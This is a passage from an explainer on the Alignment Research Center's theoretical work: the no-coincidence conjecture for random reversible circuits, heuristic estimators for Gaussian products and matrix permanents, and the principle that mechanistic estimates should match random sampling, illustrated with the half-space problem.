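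The true probability is still much higher than exp(−2^n), because some circuits have the property for a structural reason. ARC's example is the circuit that negates every bit. A looser version of this structure is enough. A circuit has the property if one of the last n input bits passes through every gate without mixing with other bits and comes out negated in one of the last n positions, because any input ending in n zeros then gives an output with a 1 among its last n bits. A random three-bit gate passes on a given bit intact or negated with probability 6 × 4! × 4!/8! = 3/35. The bit therefore survives n² layers with probability (3/35)^(n²), and about a sixth of surviving bits come out negated in a suitable position. For n = 17 this gives about 2^−1,027, whereas exp(−2^17) is about 2^−189,000, so a random circuit is far more likely to have the property through this structure than by accident.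 The advice π only needs to identify this bit, and V can follow it through the circuit in one pass.

ARC chose a property so improbable that no circuit should have it by accident. With n = 17, writing down a circuit from ARC's distribution takes about 139,000 bits, so there are at most about 2^139,000 such circuits. That is far too few for any of them to be likely to have, by accident, a property with probability 2^−189,000. Accidents are likely among smaller circuits and extremely long ones, but V can handle both by brute force. If a circuit has around 2^n gates, the number of runs needed to try 2^(2n) inputs is only about the square of the circuit's size.

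### Versions that ARC discarded

Before it considered circuits, ARC tried the principle on triangles in random graphs, as it told readers in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Each graph has three groups of n vertices, and any two vertices from different groups are connected with probability around 1/√n. The number of triangles then has a mean of around n^1.5 and a standard deviation of around n^0.75. ARC counts n^(1.75+ε) or more triangles, for some fixed ε > 0, as an outrageous coincidence. If the counts followed a normal distribution, we wouldn't expect any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to have that many by chance. V has to run in linear time here, because a polynomial-time verifier could simply count the triangles.

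In this setting the principle is true, and the proof is short. We can record the edges between each pair of groups as a matrix of 0s and 1s, and the number of triangles is the trace of the product of the three matrices. If no vertex has an unusual number of edges, so many triangles are possible only if one of these matrices, after we subtract its average, stretches some vector much more than a random matrix would. The advice is that vector, and V checks it with one multiplication. ARC found this domain too simple to be interesting, because an excess of triangles always comes from the same few kinds of structure. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to the permanent, which is similar to the determinant but very hard to compute. ARC moved on to circuits.

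ARC's first version of the conjecture for circuits used ordinary gates, n input bits and one output bit, and the property was that the circuit always outputs 1. This property isn't surprising enough, because most deep random circuits of this kind compute a constant, and even among circuits wired like Hilton's, about one in 20 always outputs 1. V could also run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept it if every output was 1, without using any advice.

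ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property of never outputting all zeros. Sampling can no longer check the property, because inputs that produce all zeros can be too rare to find. But random circuits of ordinary gates still don't behave like random functions, because AND and OR gates, unlike reversible gates, lose information, and the losses build up with depth.

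The current version could also have a flaw. ARC accepts that a clever sampling-based verifier might make the conjecture trivial, in which case ARC would revise it. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one. One reader pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always sends the all-zeros string to itself. No such circuit has the property, so a V that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture for these circuits. ARC's suggested distribution avoids this by drawing from all 40,320 gates.

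### How the conjecture differs from asking for a proof

A single input that breaks the property is enough to prove that a circuit lacks it, but proving that a circuit has it seems much harder. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class where every "no" has one. Whether a circuit has the property is a coNP question, and ARC shows that it is as hard as any other question in coNP.

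To see why, take any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit. Build a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z, that leaves x and y unchanged and negates every bit of z unless D(x) = 1. If z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has the property exactly when D never outputs 1, that is, when NOT D is a tautology. A verifier that accepted every circuit with the property and no others would give a short proof for every tautology. NP would then equal coNP, which ARC, like most complexity theorists, doesn't believe.

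The conjecture is weaker because V only has to reject 99 per cent of random circuits. ARC compares this with random strings of bits. A long random string almost certainly contains between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent zeros, but not every string does. Similarly, V can accept any circuit with an unusual mix of gates, in case it is structured, because hardly any random circuits have such a mix.

V can't avoid accepting some circuits that lack the property. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. Only the 2^n settings of the middle n bits matter, and each breaks the property with probability 2^(−n), so the probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V must accept every circuit in this family that has the property, but it has no quick way to tell which ones do, so the observation that the first n bits are unchanged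 should be enough for it to accept. V would then wrongly accept about 63 per cent of the family. This does no harm because the family is a negligible share of random circuits.

ARC regards finding such a verifier as a step towards formalising heuristic arguments. However, V could satisfy the conjecture without helping to formalise them, since its advice string might not describe any structure a person would recognise.

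### Facts that are true for no reason

Some readers doubted the principle itself. They cited Stephen Wolfram's view that the behavior of simple systems often has no explanation shorter than running them, and Gödel's result that some provable statements have only astronomically long proofs in a given formal system. If an arbitrary program happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, there may be nothing to explain.

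ARC agreed about the program. It expects a reason only when a coincidence is too improbable for the number of places where it could have occurred. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1 per cent chance of coming true, about 10 will, and none of them needs a reason. ARC also repeated that a reason can be a heuristic argument, which means that long proofs are not counterexamples. The sceptic replied that any formal system for heuristic arguments would have its own limits, and that the principle works for numbers like π only because mathematicians choose to study unusually well-behaved objects.

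This last point is close to Gowers's restriction to natural statements. ARC's conjecture instead covers every reversible circuit, however artificial. Counting bits replaces the judgement of what is natural, and it excludes programs that stop after 100 steps. But it only establishes that accidents shouldn't occur, not that every reason fits into a short advice string that a fast algorithm can check.

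There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. ARC generated small random circuits that had the property and found that the reason was obvious from the circuit in each case. This is to be expected in typical cases, because a single unmixed wire easily produces the property. But V must also accept atypical circuits that have the property, including deliberately obfuscated ones. ARC admits that its belief about large circuits rests mostly on the same intuition as Gowers's principle.

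A counterexample would also be hard to exhibit. One reader noted that it would have to be an infinite family of circuits, with a proof that they all have the property. That proof could serve as the advice for every circuit in the family. ARC replied that this argument rules out only constructive counterexamples, because someone might show that every V fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit.

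Refuting the conjecture would prove that P (the class of questions a computer can answer in polynomial time) differs from NP, and so settle one of the best-known problems in mathematics. This is because the conjecture is true if NP equals coNP, so a refutation would show that NP and coNP differ, which implies that P and NP differ too. ARC doesn't expect a proof either. It thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. But ARC thinks it is realistic to find a particular V that very likely works.

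### Raising the 99 per cent

ARC called the 99 per cent figure a lazy way to avoid deciding how V's error rate should depend on its running time. One reader worked out how to raise the figure arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, given an extra assumption.

Suppose that V wrongly accepts at most 1 per cent of the circuits that lack the property. Whether V wrongly accepts C is an NP question, because a "yes" can be proved with an advice string that V accepts and an input that breaks the property. Every NP question can be translated efficiently into the question of whether some circuit lacks the property. There is therefore a translation f such that f(C) lacks the property exactly when V wrongly accepts C. The improved verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C):

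- If C has the property, V accepts it rightly. So f(C) also has the property, and V accepts that too.
- If V wrongly accepts C, then f(C) lacks the property, and V may well reject it.

The extra assumption is that each round catches at least a fixed fraction δ of the wrongly accepted circuits in this way. After m rounds the error rate is at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)^m. With δ = 0.1, it takes 88 rounds to bring the rate below one in a million. However, each round translates circuits into larger ones, so the bound on V's running time grows exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the error rate.

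This could be evidence against the conjecture, since a verifier with no errors would imply NP = coNP, and the reader who found the argument was inclined to think the conjecture false. ARC's researchers thought a verifier whose running time grows exponentially in 1/ε was plausible and said that it wouldn't much reduce their confidence in the conjecture, though they saw no particular reason to believe the extra assumption. But if the running time grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), V could feasibly avoid errors entirely, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size and its error rate could be made too small to include even one of them.

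### From circuits to random neural networks

ARC is ultimately interested in trained networks, which are surprising because their loss is far lower than a random network's. One reader proposed a version of the conjecture that replaces circuits with transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and P(C) with low average loss. This version has the same flaw as ARC's first version for circuits. Apart from the difficulty of replacing random draws with deterministic ones, V could ignore the advice and estimate the average loss well by testing the network on a modest number of inputs.

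Dunbar and Aaronson instead looked for neural networks that behave like random functions when their weights are random. They consider networks with n numbers in each layer, no biases, and Gaussian weights scaled so that values neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. In a very wide network, the correlation between the values that two different inputs produce at one layer determines their correlation at the next. If the correlation is 0 at one layer, then at the next it is

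E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²],

where σ is the activation function and z is a standard Gaussian variable. This is zero only if σ has an average of zero. Dunbar and Aaronson show that the correlation between any two inputs, unless one is a multiple of the other, then decays exponentially with depth, provided σ is nonlinear. If the average isn't zero, the correlation settles at a positive value.

Tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetric about zero, meets the condition, but ReLU doesn't. Two inputs that are uncorrelated at one layer of a ReLU network have a correlation of 1/π (about 0.32) at the next layer and 0.49 at the one after. The correlation keeps rising towards 1 in later layers, so a deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output, up to scale, for every input. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU gives it an average of zero, and small correlations then shrink by about 27 per cent per layer.

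The result depends on an approximation for wide networks that leaves out small corrections, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with depth. At depth around log n, the difference between the outputs and independent ones shrinks only polynomially in n, whereas for random reversible circuits it shrinks exponentially.

Dunbar and Aaronson also propose a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. The property is that none of the 2^n inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. The conditions on V are the same as in ARC's conjecture. They are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true.

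As worded, it is probably false for a reason unrelated to explanations. Each output is all negative with probability 2^(−n), and there are 2^n inputs, so a random network has one such output on average. If we treat the outputs as independent, which assumes more than the theorem proves, the probability that there are none is about 1/e. More than a third of random networks would then have the property, and V can't accept all of those while rejecting 99 per cent of random networks. Requiring only the first n/2 numbers to be negative would fix this. About 2^(n/2) inputs should then give such an output, and the probability that none does falls to about exp(−2^(n/2)).

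## Gaussian products and matrix permanents: combining partial arguments

The verifier in ARC's no-coincidence conjecture reads one advice string and either accepts or rejects it. A heuristic estimator has to return a number, and it may receive several arguments that each cover only part of the structure. Gaussian products and matrix permanents show how hard it can be to combine such arguments. The small examples below take a few lines of arithmetic, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve large ones exactly.

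### The average product of four Gaussian variables

Let Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and Z₄ be jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, where every pair has correlation 0.5. Under the presumption of independence, we estimate the mean of their product as 0, because each variable has mean 0.

A formula that Isserlis published in 1918 gives the exact answer. Split the variables into pairs in every possible way, multiply the covariances of the pairs, and add up the results. Four variables have three pairings:

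E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Cov(Z₁,Z₂)Cov(Z₃,Z₄) + Cov(Z₁,Z₃)Cov(Z₂,Z₄) + Cov(Z₁,Z₄)Cov(Z₂,Z₃).

Each term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average is 0.75.

Suppose an argument includes only the correlations between Z₁ and Z₂ and between Z₃ and Z₄. This supplies one of the three terms. The estimator sets the other covariances to zero and returns 0.25, which would be correct if the two pairs were independent of each other. Adding the other two pairings one at a time raises the estimate to 0.5 and then to 0.75.

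The estimate improves at every step only because all three terms are positive. Suppose instead that Z₂ has a correlation of −0.4 with both Z₃ and Z₄, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0.4. The terms are then 0.16, −0.16 and −0.16, and the true average is −0.16. With no arguments, the estimate is 0. Adding the argument about Z₁Z₂ and Z₃Z₄, which is still true, changes the estimate to 0.16 and doubles the error.

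Christiano and colleagues studied this problem in their 2024 paper because it contains the main difficulty in averaging the output of a circuit that adds and multiplies real numbers. Sums are easy to average, but the average of a product depends on how its factors vary together. The number of pairings also grows quickly, reaching 654,729,075 for 20 variables. One short argument can cover many pairings at once. For example, we can divide the 20 variables into five groups of four and pair variables only within their group. Multiplying five sums of three terms covers 3⁵ = 243 pairings, a tiny share of the total.

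### The permanent of a two-by-two matrix

To calculate the permanent of an n × n matrix A, choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, and multiply the chosen entries. The permanent is the sum of these products over all n! possible choices:

perm(A) = Σ A₁,σ(1) × A₂,σ(2) × … × Aₙ,σ(n),

where σ runs over the permutations of 1 to n. The determinant uses the same products but puts a minus sign on half of them. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but no fast method is known for permanents.

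The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Suppose an estimator has only the row sums, 3 and 7. The average entry is 1.5 in the first row and 3.5 in the second. If we presume the column choices in the two rows are independent, the average product is 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25. The permanent is a sum of two products, so the estimate is 10.5. This is slightly too high because the average also includes 1 × 3 and 2 × 4, whose factors share a column.

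The column sums, 4 and 6, give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 by the same reasoning. An even cruder estimate uses only the sum of all the entries, 10. The average entry is then 2.5, and the estimate is 2 × 2.5² = 12.5.

To combine the row and column sums, start from 12.5. The row sums lower this estimate by a factor of 10.5/12.5 = 0.84, and the column sums lower it by a factor of 12/12.5 = 0.96. Treating the two corrections as independent, we apply both:

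12.5 × 0.84 × 0.96 = 10.08.

This is also the exact permanent of the matrix with rows (1.2, 1.8) and (2.8, 4.2), where each entry is its row sum times its column sum, divided by the total. That matrix has the same row and column sums as the original but no structure beyond them. Here the combined estimate is closer to 10 than the estimate from either argument alone.

### Counting the same correction twice

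The same rule fails badly for the matrix with rows (20, 1) and (1, 1), whose permanent is 21. The estimate from the row sums alone is exactly 21, and so is the estimate from the column sums alone. Combining them gives 6.67, less than a third of the true value.

The whole-matrix estimate is 66.1, mostly because it includes the product of the entry 20 with itself. The row sums correct for this, since a product can't use two entries from the same row. The column sums also correct for it, and the combined estimate applies both corrections in full.

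Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022 when estimating the total weight of a network's Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point exactly once. They combined an estimate based on the connections leaving each point with one based on the connections entering it. When a few connections had most of the weight, the result was much worse than a naive estimate that used neither. This was again because both of the estimates they combined included a correction for picking the same connection twice. Once they allowed for this overlap, the combined estimate was typically much better than either of the original two.

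The 2024 paper has a similar correction for permanents, which starts from the average product of n different entries instead of the whole-matrix estimate. It gives exactly 21 for the matrix with the large entry. But for the original matrix it gives 10.8, which is further from 10 than the earlier 10.08.

| Information used | Rows (1, 2), (3, 4) | Rows (20, 1), (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the whole matrix | 12.5 | 66.1 |
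| Row sums | 10.5 | 21 |
| Column sums | 12 | 21 |
| Row and column sums | 10.08 | 6.67 |
| Row and column sums, starting from different entries | 10.8 | 21 |
| True permanent | 10 | 21 |

### Coherence properties

Each of these rules came from thinking about one particular problem. A general estimator would need a rule that works for any arguments, and the six properties in the 2022 paper are meant to narrow the search. Besides the presumption of independence, they include a rule for sums,

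G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π),

where Π is a set of arguments and a and b are constants. They also include respect for proofs: if someone can prove that X ≥ 0, there should be an argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π.

According to Christiano and colleagues, tracking chosen covariances and cumulants and setting the rest to zero satisfies every property except respect for proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, that X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and that Y and Z do too. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, so the method sets it to zero. It then estimates

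E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. We could raise the estimate to 0, but this would assume that the missing term exactly cancels the known ones. It could also break the rule for sums. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which assumes that X and Z are related only through Y. The estimate is then 0.42. The same problem arises with higher cumulants, where the 2022 paper has no efficient solution.

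An estimator can have some of the properties and still be unreasonable. Neyman found an algorithm for Boolean circuits that satisfies the rule for sums and respects proofs. But Christiano and colleagues point out that its estimates change when someone adds an argument containing no information.

### Selectively chosen arguments

The main open problem in the 2022 paper is to find an estimator that accepts good informal arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Suppose that mathematicians have a convincing heuristic argument that X is about μ, and that they would be very surprised to see this figure change much. There should then be a formal version π of their argument such that

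G(X | Π) ≈ μ for every Π that contains π.

The other arguments in Π may come from someone trying to mislead the estimator. For example, once an estimator has the standard argument for the number of twin primes below N, no further arguments should change its estimate much. An estimator could pass any fixed set of such tests by having the answers built in, so Christiano and colleagues want to test candidates on examples their designers haven't seen.

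Some quantities make this kind of stability impossible. One example is a sum of 10,000 terms, each 1 or −1, with no visible pattern. The estimate with no arguments is 0, and such a sum usually lies within about 200 of that. Someone can push the estimate to about 5,000 by calculating only the terms that equal 1, since there are about 5,000 of them. Every calculation is correct, but the estimate is far worse than before, and it becomes reliable again only after they have calculated most of the terms.

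Letting an opponent reply doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 3,000 terms equal 2 and 6,000 equal −1, so the total is 0. Two debaters take turns, one presenting a term that equals 2 and the other a term that equals −1. After 3,000 turns each, the estimate is 6,000 − 3,000 = 3,000. The debater arguing for a high total moves the estimate more with each term, despite being no more correct. In a similar infinite sum from the 2022 paper, the estimate grows without limit although the true value is finite.

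Proven bounds on a quantity don't guarantee a stable estimate either. The 2022 paper constructs a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but someone could keep moving its estimate back and forth between nearly −1 and nearly 1 by calculating more terms.

A person who knew that someone had picked the arguments to make a total look large would discount them. The estimator can't do this, because it has no information about how they were selected. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues thought the problem was probably limited to badly behaved quantities, such as infinite sums that stay finite only because positive and negative terms cancel. They wrote that their goal would be impossible if the problem also affected ordinary quantities.

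Surprise accounting offers some protection because it penalizes long explanations, and a list of 5,000 calculated terms is very long. Christiano and colleagues suggest using it to search for good arguments, but that wouldn't stop bad arguments given to an estimator from distorting its estimates.

### The principle of unpredictable errors

The 2024 paper also requires that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors, which concerns combining arguments more directly. This principle of unpredictable errors comes from Bayesian probability. A rational person who expects new evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now, so their current estimate is their best guess of their future one.

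The paper's first formal version is the iterated-estimation property. If Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the first Gaussian example, the estimate is 0.25 after one pairing and 0.5 after two. An estimator with only the first pairing should predict that the second will leave its estimate at 0.25, because the new term could be positive or negative.

A related property, error orthogonality, also requires that the estimator can't predict its error in Y from its estimate of another quantity X. Otherwise, it could improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of its estimate of X.

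Both properties are hard to use because they concern G's estimates of its own output. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′), so satisfying the property doesn't constrain how it handles ordinary quantities. The properties also don't determine the answer to any simple problem, such as whether the row and column sums of a matrix should give an estimate of 10.08 or 10.8.

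### Accuracy over many problems

The second formal version, accuracy, avoids this circularity by averaging errors over a distribution D of similar problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) X] = 0,

where the average is over problems Y drawn from D. If X = 1, the errors must average zero. If X is the row-sum estimate of a permanent, adding any multiple of that estimate must not reduce the mean squared error. The estimator should also be accurate with respect to its own output, so that multiplying all its estimates by a constant wouldn't improve them.

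Linear regression automatically produces accurate combinations of the separate estimates by choosing the weights that minimise the mean squared error over D. When Christiano and colleagues applied it to both problems, they found different obstacles.

For Gaussian products, they drew the covariances at random and took each argument's estimate to be the sum of the pairings it covers. The right weights depend on how many pairings the arguments share. Suppose there are four variables, and two arguments each cover two of the three pairings, with one in common. If all correlations are 0.5, the true value is 0.75 and each argument's estimate is 0.5. Adding the estimates gives 1, because the shared pairing is counted twice. Regression gives each estimate a weight of 2/3, which yields 0.67.

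Counting the shared pairings is easy here, but short arguments can cover exponentially many pairings. The 2024 paper proves that counting the shared pairings is then #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof starts from a logic puzzle in which several conditions must all hold. One argument has a pairing for each way of setting the puzzle's variables to true or false. The other argument shares only the pairings whose settings solve the puzzle, so the number of shared pairings equals the number of solutions.

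This rules out an efficient general method for finding the exact regression weights, assuming that #P-hard problems have no fast solution. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other efficient method combines the arguments accurately. Random sampling can estimate the overlap, but their method may take exponentially long when two arguments are nearly identical.

For permanents, regression is easy but can give impossible answers. Let D be the two-by-two matrices whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and let R, C and W be the row-sum, column-sum and whole-matrix estimates. The regression estimate from all three is

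R + C − W + 1/2.

For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), this gives 10.5. With rows (20, 1) and (1, 1), it gives about −23.6, although a sum of products of positive numbers can't be negative. The rule RC/W, which gave 10.08 and 6.67, never produces a negative estimate for a matrix of positive numbers, but its errors don't average zero. One could use regression for most matrices and return a fixed number whenever no entry is negative. The 2024 paper rejects this patch because the fixed number ignores the row and column sums.

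Accuracy also depends on the choice of D. The regression formula suits matrices whose entries average zero, and positive matrices would need a different formula. Christiano and colleagues want an estimate to follow from the arguments alone, and they consider the arbitrary choice of D perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach.

For these reasons they rejected accuracy as a formal version of the principle. They still believe a good estimator should have unpredictable errors, but the Alignment Research Center's October 2024 *Research update* leaves open how to state this formally. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 paper gives a general rule for combining arguments.

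The 2024 paper ends by proposing a different way to represent structure in neural networks. One would fit a model of how the values inside the network are distributed at each layer, instead of listing separate arguments. To explain a behaviour, one would search for the model that best meets two requirements: it should be consistent from one layer to the next, and it should account for the behaviour. A Gaussian model of each layer is a simple example, but Christiano and colleagues expect that explaining arbitrary behaviour will take a much richer kind of model.

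## Random half-spaces and the aim of matching sampling

Christiano and colleagues listed properties that a good estimator should have, but had no way to tell when a method was good enough. In 2025 ARC adopted the standard that a mechanistic estimate, one deduced from how a computation works, should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same running time.

The purpose is to estimate the probabilities of rare events. ARC imagines a program that inspects an AI system's outputs and returns 1 if an output is catastrophic. Suppose it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each of which is met on one input in a million. If the system's structure implies that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find such an output, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities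 separately. ARC would like to train AI systems to lower such estimates.

### The matching sampling principle

Let M_θ be a neural network, or any other function, with architecture M and parameters θ. It takes n input bits and returns a number. In ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle, every architecture M has an estimator G_M, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant times as long as θ. Given π, the estimator meets three conditions for every tolerance ε > 0:

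1. Its running time is at most a constant times Time(M_θ)/ε², where Time(M_θ) is the time of one run.
2. Its squared error satisfies (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ].
3. It is mechanistic.

The first two conditions come from sampling with 1/ε² draws, which takes 1/ε² runs and has a mean squared error of ε² Var[M_θ]. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as sampling with 10,000 draws.

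ARC keeps π short partly because it wants to learn π alongside the parameters. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than could fit in a description of the object's own size.

This version has a loophole. The average output is a single number, so π can simply state it and G_M can copy it. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The explanation is fixed before c is drawn at random, and the estimator must then estimate the average over x for that c. The second condition becomes

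E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

Cheating would now require π to contain an answer for every context. A 40-bit context has about 1.1 trillion possible values, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as a network with a billion parameters. The list would fit if the context had only a few bits.

The estimator has to be accurate only on average over c. If it had to be accurate for every c, then for a function that runs c as a program on x, it would have to estimate the output of even the worst possible program without any advice about it. The averaged condition is still demanding for such a function, because the estimates must converge to the right answer for every program as ε shrinks. ARC thinks this would probably require a systematic search for structure.

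### Building the advice during training

An explanation is of little use if it can't be found, so ARC has a second version of the principle, which it calls "train and explain". A random seed s determines the initial weights and the choice of training data, and a training algorithm T maps s to parameters θ. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces π, taking at most a constant times as long as T. The second condition now averages over s as well as c.

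E can follow the training and record structure as it forms. If E takes as long as T, explaining the network doubles the computation needed to produce it, which ARC considers small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. The first version, with context added, is the special case where T and E both have unlimited time, so T can choose the worst parameters and E can choose the most helpful advice.

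An explaining algorithm may also need to follow the network's training. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling code, is possible. It ensures that if two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which one was scrambled. If a network's weights were obfuscated this way, ARC expects that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless. An explaining algorithm that had followed the training could still describe the structure.

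G_M doesn't have to check that π is true. For example, T might try many random settings of θ and keep the one with the highest average output. E can detect this and record it in π but has no short way to prove it, so G_M has to use π without verifying it. ARC estimates that verifiable advice would multiply the permitted running time by the length of θ, and doesn't expect that to be feasible in practice. The principle also avoids the problem of deliberately misleading arguments, because it only requires that good advice exist or that E produce it.

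### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its usual rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a crude heuristic argument estimates the average output of a function of n bits as 0, and the function then returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2^n, because it counts the hundred known outputs and keeps its estimate of 0 for all the others. For n = 20, this is about 0.0001.

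If the function always returns 1, sampling gives exactly the right answer and the mechanistic estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. ARC believes that there is then a short explanation of why this happens, and the estimator may answer 1 only if it receives that explanation.

The starting estimate doesn't have to be 0. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) starts a similar example from 1/2, so the estimate after a hundred 1s is 1/2 + 50/2^n.

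A mechanistic estimator can use randomness, for example to choose a hundred inputs to check, as long as it doesn't generalise from them to the rest. Removing randomness from a method doesn't make it mechanistic. A pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into bits that look random, can replace the random draws in any sampling method. Gabriel Wu points out that the resulting method is deterministic but still generalises from checked inputs to unchecked ones.

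ARC also applies its rule to parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator is not allowed to assume that they are correlated in general, even if the samples come from a mechanistic model of an earlier layer. Covariance propagation can be a borderline case. Finding the covariance of two values after a ReLU requires an integral that has no simple formula, so programs approximate it numerically or by sampling. Gabriel Wu accepts sampling here because the problem has only two dimensions, so enough samples can cover it. ARC's later rule seems to exclude such sampling.

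A mechanistic estimate can also be very inaccurate. Gabriel Wu gives the example of counting valid Sudoku grids. There are 9^81 ways to fill a grid, and a valid grid must satisfy 27 constraints, one for each row, column and box. Treating all the constraints as independent gives an estimate of about 0.00003 valid grids. If we fill every box correctly first and treat only the row and column constraints as independent, the estimate rises to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10^21.

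### Whether the principle can be tested

Ordinary sampling already meets the first two conditions, on average over its draws, so the principle would be trivial without the third. But the third condition depends on the term "mechanistic", which is undefined, so nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole. ARC acknowledges that the statement isn't fully formal, but says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research.

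One can still test an algorithm for a specific problem by comparing its error and running time with those of sampling, then reading the algorithm to see whether it generalises from samples. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation* suggests checking whether a borderline algorithm helps with the tasks ARC needs it for. The note is informal, and its author has since warned that it contains major errors.

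Failures are harder to interpret, because if an estimator does worse than sampling, ARC concludes that π left out some of the structure, and one can always hope for a better π. A formal definition of "mechanistic" wouldn't solve this, because the principle is that an estimator and an explanation exist, and it gives no method for finding them. The "train and explain" version is easier to challenge because it limits the time for finding π. ARC would also regard continued failure to find good toy examples of turning structure into advice as a major warning sign.

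### A random table of 1,024 bits

Sampling works because random inputs are probably representative. To show how a method could compete without assuming this, ARC considers a function of 100 bits that returns 1 on about 49 per cent of inputs, although a crude argument predicts 50 per cent. Sampling detects the difference with about 10,000 draws. The difference is too large to be chance over 2^100 inputs, so ARC expects it to have a structural cause. For example, some gates might share inputs, and π could include this fact.

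Alternatively, the function might depend only on its first 10 bits, which makes it effectively a table of 1,024 output bits. If these are as random as coin tosses, the share of 1s typically differs from a half by about 1.6 percentage points, so a share of 49 per cent needs no explanation. π then contains only the fact that the other 90 input bits don't matter, and the estimator has to look up the table entries itself.

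Suppose it has time to check 512 entries. It guesses 1/2 for each of the other 512, and each guess has a variance of 1/4. The mean squared error is

512 × (1/4) / 1,024² ≈ 0.00012.

With 512 random draws, the error is (1/4)/512 ≈ 0.00049, or four times as large. One factor of two comes from never checking the same entry twice, which requires knowing that only 10 bits matter. The other comes from not generalising from the checked entries to the rest. If we checked 512 different entries and assumed that the rest had the same average, the error would be 0.00024.

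If the estimator checks m entries, the ratio of its squared error to that of m random draws is m(1,024 − m)/1,024². This ratio is highest at m = 512, where it is 1/4, so the estimator's typical error is at most half that of sampling. This is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general, though it hopes to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

The calculation assumes that the table is random. If 90 per cent of the entries were 1, the estimator would return about 0.7 after 512 checks, while sampling would return about 0.9. To avoid this error, the estimator would need a π that includes the excess of 1s.

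### The half-space problem

The first problem ARC tackled under its new standard was geometric. Given k random vectors v₁, …, v_k, each with n entries and length 1, what is the probability that another random vector x has a nonnegative dot product with all of them? The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is nonnegative when the angle between them is at most 90 degrees.

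Each of the k conditions restricts x to one side of a plane through the origin, called a half-space, so the answer is the fraction of directions that lie in all k half-spaces. With the signs reversed, this is the probability that a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. Sampling 1/ε² vectors x takes about kn/ε² operations. The v's are the context c, and there is no advice because there are no parameters θ.

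Each condition holds with probability 1/2, so the presumption of independence gives 2^−k. This is exactly right on average over random v's, but any particular set of vectors has its own answer. For two vectors with dot product ρ, it is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

There is a similar formula for three vectors, but no comparably simple one for four or more.

### Multiplying in one constraint at a time

Let h_t(x) be 1 if x has a nonnegative dot product with v_t, and 0 otherwise. The product h₁(x) × … × h_k(x) is 1 when x meets every condition, so the answer is the average of this product. ARC's algorithm builds up an approximation to it:

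1. Start with the constant function 1.
2. Multiply the current function by the next h_t.
3. Replace the result with the closest polynomial in the entries of x of degree at most d, where "closest" means having the smallest mean squared difference over random x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining vectors, then calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

Without step 3, the calculation would be exact, but the function would become more complicated with each factor.

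We can do the first few steps by hand with d = 1. The length of x doesn't affect any signs, so we can take its entries to be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of x with v_t, which we call z_t, then has the same distribution. The closest linear function to h₁ is

1/2 + z₁/√(2π).

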